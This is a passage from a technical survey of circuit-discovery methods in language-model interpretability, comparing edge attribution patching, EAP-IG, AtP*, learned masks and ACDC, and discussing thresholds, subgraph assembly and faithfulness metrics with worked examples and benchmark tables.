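Apart from its sign, the EAP score is also the derivative of $m$ with respect to the edge's mask entry $i_e$ when every mask entry is 1. If the replacement activations are zeros, it is essentially the importance score that Michel, Levy and Neubig used in 2019 to prune attention heads, applied to edges instead of heads.

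EAP doesn't work with KL divergence as the measure. Before any ablation, the divergence from the full model is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task measures such as the logit difference.

EAP's estimates were not very accurate. On the Docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variance in exact scores and overstated effects by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Scores can be wrong about the size of effects and still separate the edges that matter from the rest. On IOI, for example, only six edges outside the published circuit scored beyond ±0.25. The Docstring result improved further when ACDC was run on the edges that EAP had kept.

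Recovering a published circuit is weak evidence of success, though. When Hanna and colleagues tested the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit, its faithfulness was 0%.

### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

A gradient describes the model only near the clean activation, and the corrupted activation may be far away. Suppose the output is $\min(z, 1)$, with $z = 2$ on the clean prompt and $z = 0$ on the corrupted one. Replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the exact score is −1. But the gradient is 0 at $z = 2$ because the output is flat there. The EAP score is therefore $0 \times (-2) = 0$, and EAP discards an edge that accounts for the entire change in output.

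If the two prompts are swapped, EAP overestimates the effect instead. The clean value is now 0, where the gradient is 1, so EAP predicts a rise of 2 when the output rises by only 1. Syed and colleagues found that their largest overestimates came from curves of this shape, which are steep at first and then flatten.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to score the inputs of a network. The method averages the gradient along the path between the two values. The gradient is 0 between $z = 2$ and $z = 1$, and it is 1 between $z = 1$ and $z = 0$, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying the average by the difference in $z$ gives $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$, which is the exact score. In one dimension the result is always exact, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

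Hanna and colleagues combined the two methods as EAP-IG. They run the model on blends of the clean and corrupted token embeddings, $x$ and $x'$, and average the gradients from $N$ blends:

$$\hat S_{\mathrm{IG}}(e) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_v m\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{N}(x - x')\Big)$$

With $N = 1$ this is EAP. With $N = 5$, the example has gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 at $z$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which average 0.4 and give a score of −0.8. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the blended prompts move the model away from the point where the gradient is zero.

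In a real network, an edge's EAP-IG score can differ from its exact score no matter how many steps the researcher takes, because blending the embeddings moves all the activations inside the model at once, and not along straight lines. Moving them all at once can help. In the example of the two redundant edges, $a$ and $b$ fall together, so the average gradient is 0.5 and each edge scores −0.5. EAP-IG therefore keeps both edges, although their exact scores are 0.

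Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and exact scores on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. The circuits had 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was faithful. The figures below are normalised faithfulness scores.

| Task and example | EAP-IG compared with EAP | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Little difference; both level off near 0.6 | Soon pass 0.8 |
| Gender bias: "The nurse said that", continued with "she" | Little difference; both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
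| Greater-Than | About 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear lead |
| Capitals: "Tirana, the capital of", continued with "Albania" | At least 0.2 higher at every size | No clear lead |
| Subject–verb agreement: "The keys on the cabinet", continued with "are" | Far higher; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges | Avoid EAP's failure |
| Categories: "diamonds, and other", continued with "gems" | The gap is large and grows with size | Below EAP-IG with KL divergence |

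On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which the task needs. Many heads in its circuits had no incoming edges, so they received nothing from the clean prompt. After Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, nothing remained of the EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges. On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP reached only half that level with the same number of edges. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may score well partly because it leaves out heads that hurt performance.

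EAP-IG succeeds without estimating every edge better than EAP does. Its scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, always higher than EAP's, but its average error was not consistently smaller. EAP's ranking of all 32,491 edges was closer to the exact ranking, and EAP-IG's was closer only among roughly the top 50. Most edges never enter a circuit, so their order has little effect on which circuit is found.

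The method also needs few steps. Three gave high faithfulness, and Hanna and colleagues used five, which takes about five times as much compute as EAP. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs did about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. The gain seems to come mainly from including a gradient taken away from the clean prompt, and less from computing the integral accurately. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, where exact scores would have taken too much compute, EAP-IG again did at least as well as EAP.

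### AtP\*: saturated attention and cancelling effects

In a method they call AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues kept the single gradient but fixed two cases in which it misses important components. They scored nodes at each token position, where a node is either the query, key, value or output of an attention head or a single MLP neuron. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

Gradient-based scores can fail when attention saturates. A head uses its query and keys to compute a score for each earlier token, and softmax converts these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If one token's score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and small changes in the score barely affect it. With only two tokens, a gap of 5 between their scores gives the higher one a weight of 0.993, and the slope of the weight with respect to the gap is 0.0066. If a corrupted query reduces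 the gap to 0, the weight drops to 0.5, a change of −0.493. The gradient estimate is $-5 \times 0.0066 \approx -0.033$, about one fifteenth of the true change.

The repair is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query, the estimate becomes

$$\big(\text{attn}_{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}_{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \nabla_{\text{attn}}\, m$$

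where $\text{attn}_{\text{patched}}$ combines the corrupted query with the clean keys. Keys need a similar calculation. Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

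To handle this, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. If the indirect effect runs through a single layer, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 1.00, which keeps the average well away from zero. GradDrop takes $L$ backward passes for a model with $L$ layers, or about half that if the code reuses intermediate results.

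In the 12-billion-parameter model, the attention repair removed most of the misses among attention nodes on a prompt about cities and countries, and GradDrop corrected the worst misses among neurons. But which effects cancel depends on the prompt. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs, GradDrop helped less, and its extra computation was harder to justify.

They treat these scores as provisional. They rank the nodes by estimated effect, then work down the list with exact patching, which exposes any node with an inflated estimate. This could still miss important nodes far down the list, so they ablate random subsets of the remaining nodes and use the results to set an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect they may have missed.

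AtP\* does not score edges. The saturation it repairs does affect EAP, though, since many edges end at a query or key input.

### Learned masks

All the scores so far, except ACDC's, measure one component while the others remain intact, but in the finished circuit most of the others are ablated. Learned masks address this mismatch by training all the mask entries together.

The method began as Subnetwork Probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush designed to test what linguistic information a trained model contains (*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, 2021). They looked for a subnetwork from which a simple classifier could read that information. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to find circuits. They removed the classifier, trained the mask to keep the output close to the full model's in KL divergence, and mixed clean activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros.

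A mask entry of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so these methods let each entry take any value between 0 and 1 during training. If a gate is at 0.7, the receiving component gets 70% of the clean signal and 30% of the replacement. The original weights of the model stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the gates to minimise

$$\text{divergence from the full model} + \lambda \times \text{expected number of gates above 0}$$

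The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a component. To make the second term trainable, each gate $g$ is partly random:

$$s = \sigma\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\ln\tfrac{U}{1-U} + \theta\big)\Big), \qquad g = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\theta$ is the value that training adjusts, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ controls how sharply the gate switches. Stretching the sigmoid's output to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipping it gives the gate a real chance of being exactly 0 or 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the gate more likely to be open, and the expected number of open gates changes smoothly with $\theta$. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula with one gate per model weight.

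In the example of the two redundant edges, training would keep one edge and drop the other. Dropping both would destroy the output, and the objective would penalize keeping a second edge that adds nothing. The objective doesn't determine which edge training keeps.

While Subnetwork Probing puts gates on nodes, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduces Edge Pruning, which puts a gate on every edge. Each component's input is then the same sum as in a masked run, but with fractional mask entries. Instead of using a fixed penalty, Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of edges to remove and raise it gradually during training. They also had to add gates on whole nodes, because training with edge gates alone tended to stall with too many edges left. After training, they round the gates to 0 or 1.

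Edge Pruning was compared with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 Small, using separate prompts to find and test the circuits. On single-template IOI and a pronoun task, it did about as well as the others in larger circuits and better in very small ones. It was clearly more faithful on Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates. On the latter, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges to be equally faithful. Edge Pruning also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. Faithfulness was measured by KL divergence, which gives Edge Pruning an advantage because it trains on that measure, but it also found better circuits by logit difference or probability difference on all four tasks. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

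The method scales to large models but needs more memory. In CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 3.88 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges that matched the full model on a task with Boolean expressions. Ordinary transformer code keeps only a running sum in the residual stream. Edge gates give every component a different sum, so the program has to store all earlier outputs separately, and training on a model of this size had to run across multiple GPUs.

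Learned masks have other drawbacks. EAP gives one ranking from which researchers can cut circuits of any size, whereas a learned mask is specific to the $\lambda$ or target used to train it, so another size usually requires another training run. The gates are also poor attribution scores. Two edges with gates at 1 may differ greatly in importance, and a gate may be at 0 only because another edge has the same effect. Finally, the optimiser searches for any mask that reproduces the output, so it could find combinations of edges that the full model doesn't rely on.

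### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark tested the main scorers under the same conditions on models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computed the area between the resulting curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better. For a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, they instead report the AUC for finding its edges. The table shows some of the results. The Qwen-2.5 model has 0.5 billion parameters. The last two columns are multiple-choice tasks, one on the colours of objects and the other on easy school science.

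| Scorer | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge scores | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
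| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Node scores (single gradient) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Exact scores were the best on GPT-2 Small but poor elsewhere, and even worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts to compute them because of the running time, which may partly explain the poor results. They also point out that the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The learned mask scores edges jointly, but it wasn't the best overall either, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. Node scores did badly because including a node brings in all its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the edge budget.

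Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average. Its lead over EAP on this measure is small. Across the eleven combinations of model and task, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP averages 0.075, and EAP would be slightly ahead if IOI on Qwen-2.5 were excluded. The measure also gives little weight to small circuits, since sizes between 10% and 100% of the edges make up nine tenths of the area. Hanna and colleagues found some of their clearest differences in circuits with only a few hundred edges, about 1% of the model.

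Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found evidence that errors in the scores limit how faithful circuits are. They replaced the usual step-by-step selection of edges with an exact optimiser, which found subgraphs with much higher total EAP-IG scores but not significantly higher faithfulness. Some scores also change sign between samples of prompts.

Gradient methods remained the usual choice for scoring in 2026. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a study of anchoring (the influence of a value mentioned earlier on a later judgement), describes EAP, EAP-IG and their node versions as the scalable scoring methods used in recent work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the ordinary gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, which treats parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. It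 reports that RelP works well on both the benchmark's edges and finer components.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains its attribution method and tests it on the same benchmark with added tasks and finer nodes, such as single MLP neurons. Its rankings differ from those of earlier scorers mainly in where they place the MLPs. Claims that an MLP belongs in a circuit may therefore depend more on the choice of scorer than claims about attention heads do.

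## Setting the threshold and assembling the subgraph

Scoring gives every edge in the model a number. To turn these scores into a circuit, a researcher must decide how many edges to keep, how to treat edges that work against the right answer, and what to do with kept edges that connect to nothing. Different choices can produce different circuits from the same scores.

### From a list of scores to a connected graph

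The simplest rule keeps every edge whose score exceeds a cut-off in absolute value. But scores come in the units of the task measure, so the same cut-off can be much stricter on one task than on another. When Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on IOI, the model's average logit difference was 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, a range of 3.77. On subject–verb agreement, measured by a difference in probabilities, the range was only 0.32. A cut-off of 0.05 is about 1% of the first range and 16% of the second. Keeping the top $n$ edges avoids this problem and lets researchers compare scoring methods at equal circuit size.

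Learned masks give gates instead of a ranking, and rounding the gates to 0 or 1 can change the result. Suppose the output is $\min(a+b,\,1)$, the signals $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and training leaves both gates at 0.45. The output is 0.9, but rounding closes both gates and the output drops to 0. The random gates described earlier reduce this risk because training pushes most of them to 0 or 1. Each circuit size needs its own training run, so Conmy and colleagues trained Subnetwork Probing with 32 values of the penalty $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 250.

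A list of high-scoring edges may not form a connected graph. Suppose the four strongest edges run from the embedding to an MLP $m$ (0.6), from a head $h$ to the output (0.5), from the embedding to another MLP $g$ (0.3) and from $m$ to $h$ (0.2). Keeping only the top three leaves $m$ and $g$ with no outgoing edges and $h$ with no incoming ones, so no path leads from the embedding to the output.

Hanna and colleagues remove such dead ends by deleting every node that has no incoming or no outgoing edge, along with its remaining edges, and repeating until nothing changes. In the example, this deletes the whole circuit. On subject–verb agreement, pruning reduced their 1,000-edge EAP circuit to 807 edges and the EAP-IG circuit to 916, so the size after pruning is the one to report.

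If ablated edges carry corrupted activations, pruning disconnected nodes doesn't affect the output. A node cut off from the clean prompt outputs its corrupted activation anyway, and a node with no outgoing edges affects nothing. If ablated edges carry zeros, pruning a node with no incoming edges can change the output, because the node may still produce a constant from its bias terms.

Hanna and colleagues avoid many of these dead ends by growing the circuit backwards from the output. At each of $n$ steps, their greedy algorithm looks at all unused edges that lead into a node already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with its sender if that node isn't in the circuit yet. In the example, three steps add the edges from $h$ to the output, from $m$ to $h$, and from the embedding to $m$, which form a complete path. Every node then has an outgoing edge, although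 some may still lack an incoming one. The algorithm produced more faithful circuits than taking the top $n$ edges. It isn't guaranteed to find the connected subgraph with the highest total score, a problem that Hanna and colleagues think is probably NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) also searches backwards, but it scores whole paths instead of edges. The algorithm extends a partial path one component at a time and abandons it if its effect falls below a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. The assumption fails if two extensions have effects of +0.5 and −0.5, because these cancel and the partial path appears to have no effect. With a threshold of $10^{-4}$ on IOI in GPT-2 Small, the search found 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only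 47.6% of the edges. It performed much worse on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because the threshold left too few paths for a model with more layers.

### Edges that work against the answer

Ranking edges by absolute effect mixes those that support the right answer with those that oppose it, while ranking by signed effect puts the supporting edges first. A threshold on signed effect therefore leaves out what Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the right name's logit.

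For example, in a model where effects add up, five edges might contribute 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 to the logit difference and a sixth −1.1, for a total of 3.4. The table shows the share of this total that the circuit recovers at each size.

| Edges kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed ranking | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Absolute ranking | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

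With the signed ranking, the subgraph comes close to the full model at three edges, then overshoots as more are added because the opposing edge is still missing. The absolute ranking adds the opposing edge second, when there is little for it to counteract, so the subgraph needs all six edges to match the full model.

Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores. They accept that signed scores would give circuits that perform the task better, but argue that the negative heads are a significant part of the model's behaviour and belong in the circuit. Absolute scores are the right choice for explaining the model, but if the aim is only to find components that can do the task, signed scores find them with fewer edges.

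### ACDC

ACDC decides on each edge as it reaches it, rather than ranking the edges beforehand. Let $G$ be the full model and $H$ the subgraph remaining at a given moment. The pseudocode that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations. Set $H$ equal to $G$.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
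3. At each node, go through the incoming edges one at a time, by default starting with those from later layers.
4. Remove the edge tentatively, run the model on the clean prompts with corrupted activations on all the missing edges, and compute the average KL divergence from the full model.
5. Make the removal permanent if the divergence has risen by less than the threshold $\tau$. Otherwise put the edge back.
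6. Return $H$ after the last node.

The condition in step 5 is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \parallel H \setminus \{e\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \parallel H) < \tau$$

The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but not the total. On the Docstring task, ACDC with $\tau = 0.095$ removed 1,343 of 1,377 edges, so the rule alone would have allowed a final divergence of up to about 128, but the actual divergence was 1.2. Researchers can't predict the total from $\tau$, so they have to run the algorithm at several thresholds and measure the results.

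| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the published circuit, but both score the wrong variable name above the right one on average. ACDC's high AUC on this task measures agreement with the published circuit. The 258-edge circuit matches the published circuit less well but behaves far more like the model.

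The best-known ACDC result comes from the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 Small. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC's circuit included all five types of component in the published circuit, but only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit.

On IOI, an ACDC run with $\tau = 0.0575$ found nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit, but no negative name movers. When Conmy and colleagues lowered $\tau$ to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges, including edges to and from negative heads, but it also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

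The results also depend on the measure. ACDC can use a task measure instead of KL divergence, and step 5 then compares the drop in task performance with $\tau$. Switching to a task measure lowered the AUC from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than, but barely changed it on Docstring. The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit came from a run that used a task measure (the difference in probability between valid and invalid years), so it is one good result from a setting that did poorly across the whole range of thresholds.

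One reason for the poor results is that removing an opposing edge raises the logit difference, which the rule counts as an improvement. With logit difference as the measure, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold, and some small IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Conmy and colleagues also tried requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. Whether ACDC kept an edge then depended on whether the circuit's logit difference was above or below the model's when it reached that edge. They found this unstable and recommend KL divergence as the least flawed measure they tried.

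The order in which ACDC visits edges can also affect its results. Conmy and colleagues usually went through the heads within a layer from the highest index to the lowest, but got better results on the induction task with the opposite order. The index is only a label, so we can't learn anything about how the model works from this difference.

### Redundant components

Redundancy can explain why order matters. Suppose the output is $\max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 1$, and ablation sets a signal to 0. As with the two redundant edges in the previous section, removing either signal alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. Thresholding scores computed separately for each signal therefore drops both.

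ACDC with $\tau = 0.5$ removes whichever of $a$ and $b$ it visits first and keeps the other. The circuit works, but the visiting order determines whether it contains $a$ or $b$, and nothing in it shows that the model has both.

With a weaker component $c = 1$ added, the output becomes $\max(a, b) + 0.3c = 1.3$. Ablating $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the output unchanged, while ablating $c$ alone lowers it by 0.3. If the circuit can have only one component, $c$ therefore ranks first, but keeping only $c$ gives an output of 0.3, whereas keeping only $a$ or $b$ gives 1. Ranking components by their separate effects can miss the best set even when every score is exact.

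ACDC's search can also fail, because it never restores an edge it has removed. Suppose the output is $\max(a, \min(b, c))$ and all three signals are 1. The output stays at 1 with either $a$ alone or $b$ and $c$ together. If ACDC visits $a$ first, it removes $a$ because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep both $b$ and $c$. If it visits $b$ first, it removes $b$ and then $c$, and keeps only $a$.

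Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with this kind of redundancy. Its MLP outputs 1 if at least one of the two attention heads is active. ACDC found one of the two heads, and so did Subnetwork Probing, which also kept several unnecessary nodes. Ranking by gradient found neither. The test doesn't measure how often this happens in trained language models, and gradient methods can do well on real tasks despite failing it.

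### Choosing a size from the curve

Researchers usually build circuits of many sizes, plot faithfulness against the number of edges, and choose a point on the curve, since no theory determines how large a circuit should be. When Hanna and colleagues needed one circuit per task, they took the smallest that met their 85% faithfulness target. That figure is a convention, and a stricter target would give a larger circuit.

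Circuits that meet the same faithfulness target can differ greatly in size across tasks. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran ACDC on GPT-2 Small at three thresholds and kept the smallest circuit that reached 0.9 on a faithfulness score based on KL divergence. That circuit had 67 edges for choosing between "he" and "she", 211 for IOI and 502 for Docstring. None of the three thresholds produced a circuit that reached 0.9 on naming a country's capital. A fixed budget of 200 edges would therefore be more than the pronoun task needs but too small for Docstring.

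Faithfulness may also fall as the circuit grows, as in the example with an opposing edge. The smallest circuit above the target could then be an isolated peak, which a researcher who checks only that size would miss. Plotting faithfulness at neighbouring sizes guards against this, as does measuring it on prompts not used in the search. Conmy and colleagues used such held-out prompts for their induction curves.

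### Scoring the whole curve

A researcher comparing two scoring methods may not want the result to depend on one circuit size. Mueller and colleagues therefore score the entire curve in their benchmark, MIB. Let $f(C_k)$ be the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

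$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|\,1 - f(C_k)\,\big|\,dk$$

Higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. The comparison of scorers in the previous section used CMD. The benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so it counts a single neuron as a corresponding fraction of them.

If faithfulness never exceeds 1, CMD is 1 minus CPR, and the two measures rank methods identically. They can disagree when circuits outperform the full model. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 with up to a fifth of the edges and 1 with more gets a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. Another method, whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 with up to four fifths of the edges and 1 with more, gets a CPR of 1.4 and a CMD of 0.4, so it ranks higher than the first on CPR but lower on CMD.

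The benchmark also ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, as Nikankin and colleagues explain. The choice of ranking has a large effect, even with the same scores. Brunello and colleagues report that exact edge scores get a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The circuits chosen by absolute score therefore have almost the same logit difference as the model, while those chosen by signed score have an average faithfulness of 2.3, so they differ from the model by at least 1.3 on average.

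*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying a strong opposing component, because including it early lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. In the six-edge example, adding the opposing edge second reduces faithfulness from 0.35 to 0.03. The resulting two-edge circuit is a poor imitation of the model, so the penalty is fair if CMD is meant to judge circuits. It is misleading only as a judgement of the scores, because they were correct and the problem was in the selection rule.

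### Better selection from the same scores

The 2025 shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability, invited researchers to improve on the benchmark's results. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how they selected edges.

They began with the reliability of the signs. They drew ten random samples from the training prompts, with replacement, and scored every edge on each sample. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the share was 6.5%. These figures leave out edges whose average score was practically zero. The bootstrap filter keeps an edge only if the interval

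$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lies entirely beyond a chosen threshold on the positive or negative side. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores.

The filter is more lenient than one that uses a correct 95% confidence interval. The spread of bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty in the average score, so dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow. If an edge's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, one or two of the ten will typically be negative. The computed interval still runs from 0.38 to 1.62, so the filter keeps the edge if the threshold is close to zero.

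The positive–negative ratio is a compromise between signed and absolute ranking. It reserves a set share of the circuit's places for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute score. In the six-edge example, a three-edge circuit with two reserved places would contain the edges worth 1.2, 1.0 and −1.1, the same edges that absolute ranking selects. Reserving all three places would instead select 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, and recover 91% of the total. The best ratio varied with the model and task, so Nikankin and colleagues tuned it separately for each.

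Their exact optimiser, mentioned in the previous section, uses integer linear programming instead of the greedy algorithm. Its constraints require every selected node except the embedding to have an incoming edge, and every selected node except the output to have an outgoing one, so the circuit needs no pruning afterwards. A weak edge can also enter the circuit because it connects to strong ones. The computation required grows quickly with the number of edges, so they tested only models of up to two billion parameters.

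The gains were small and uneven. For CMD, combining the exact optimiser with the positive–negative ratio beat the greedy algorithm on four of six combinations of model and task, but the average over all six got slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.077. For CPR, combining the optimiser with the bootstrap filter also beat the greedy algorithm on four of six, and the average rose from 2.54 to 2.56. The largest improvement was on IOI in Qwen-2.5, where CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51.

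On the validation prompts, the bootstrap filter alone improved CPR in all six cases, but its effect on CMD was mixed. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285, so edges with unstable signs may still matter for reproducing the model's behavior. Another entry, *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025), merged the scores of three EAP-based methods with those of a warm-started version of Edge Pruning, and reported the best overall CMD and CPR on the leaderboard.

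### A learned search

ACDC and the greedy algorithm start again for every task. Khadka instead trained one neural network, a policy, to prune circuits for many tasks by reinforcement learning. At each step the policy sees the remaining edges, their EAP-IG scores and the circuit's current faithfulness. It can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining outgoing edges of one component, or stop. After each removal, one run of GPT-2 Small gives the new faithfulness. The reward is the change in

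$$\Phi = w\Big(1 - \frac{k}{K}\Big) - \lambda \max(0,\; \tau - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $K$ is the number at the start, $f$ is the faithfulness and $\tau$ is now the target for it. The weight $\lambda$ is much larger than $w$, so the policy gains by removing edges only while faithfulness stays near or above the target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve tasks (four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring) and tested it on seven others. For the pronoun and syllogism tasks, Khadka briefly trained the policy further on the task. The table compares its circuits with those from ACDC and from greedy selection by EAP-IG score, all on GPT-2 Small. Each figure is the number of edges needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9.

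| Task | ACDC | Greedy EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reaches 0.89) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuits on nine of the ten tasks in the full comparison, but needed about 3,400 to 20,000 runs of the model per task. The policy used about 2,500, excluding about 40,000 runs of extra training for each new task and about 600,000 for the original training, so the policy saves no computation overall. Khadka claims only that a pruning procedure can transfer between tasks. The evidence is that policies trained from scratch on the new tasks, for more than twice as long, mostly returned circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger.

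The experiment also shows that a ranking problem like the one in the $\max(a, b)$ example occurs in a trained model. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in the policy's circuits would be left out of a top-$n$ circuit of the same size. Deleting those edges made the circuit less faithful on nine of ten tasks. Before any extra training, the policy's circuits were also at least as faithful as the top-$n$ circuits on nine of ten tasks.

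The method still needs one threshold on fixed scores. GPT-2 Small has too many edges for the policy to search directly, so Khadka first keeps the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. The policy cannot recover an edge outside that set. Khadka left out the induction task because a faithful circuit for it required a starting set of about 16,000 edges.

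## Testing whether the subgraph reproduces the behaviour

The standard test of a finished circuit is to run the model on clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit ablated. Information that distinguishes one clean prompt from another can then reach the output only through the circuit's edges.

Some researchers reverse the test by feeding the model a corrupted prompt, copying in the circuit's activations from a clean run, and checking whether the right answer returns. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets information from the clean prompt travel along edges outside the circuit. Suppose a model solves a task through a chain from the embedding to a head $g$, from $g$ to a head $h$, and from $h$ to the output, and a proposed circuit contains only $h$ and its edge to the output. The standard test replaces what $h$ receives from $g$, so the output of $h$ is wrong and the circuit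 scores 0. The restoring test gives $h$ its activation from the clean run, which already includes the effect of $g$, so the circuit scores 1. Later components outside the circuit may also read the restored output of $h$ and pass clean information on.

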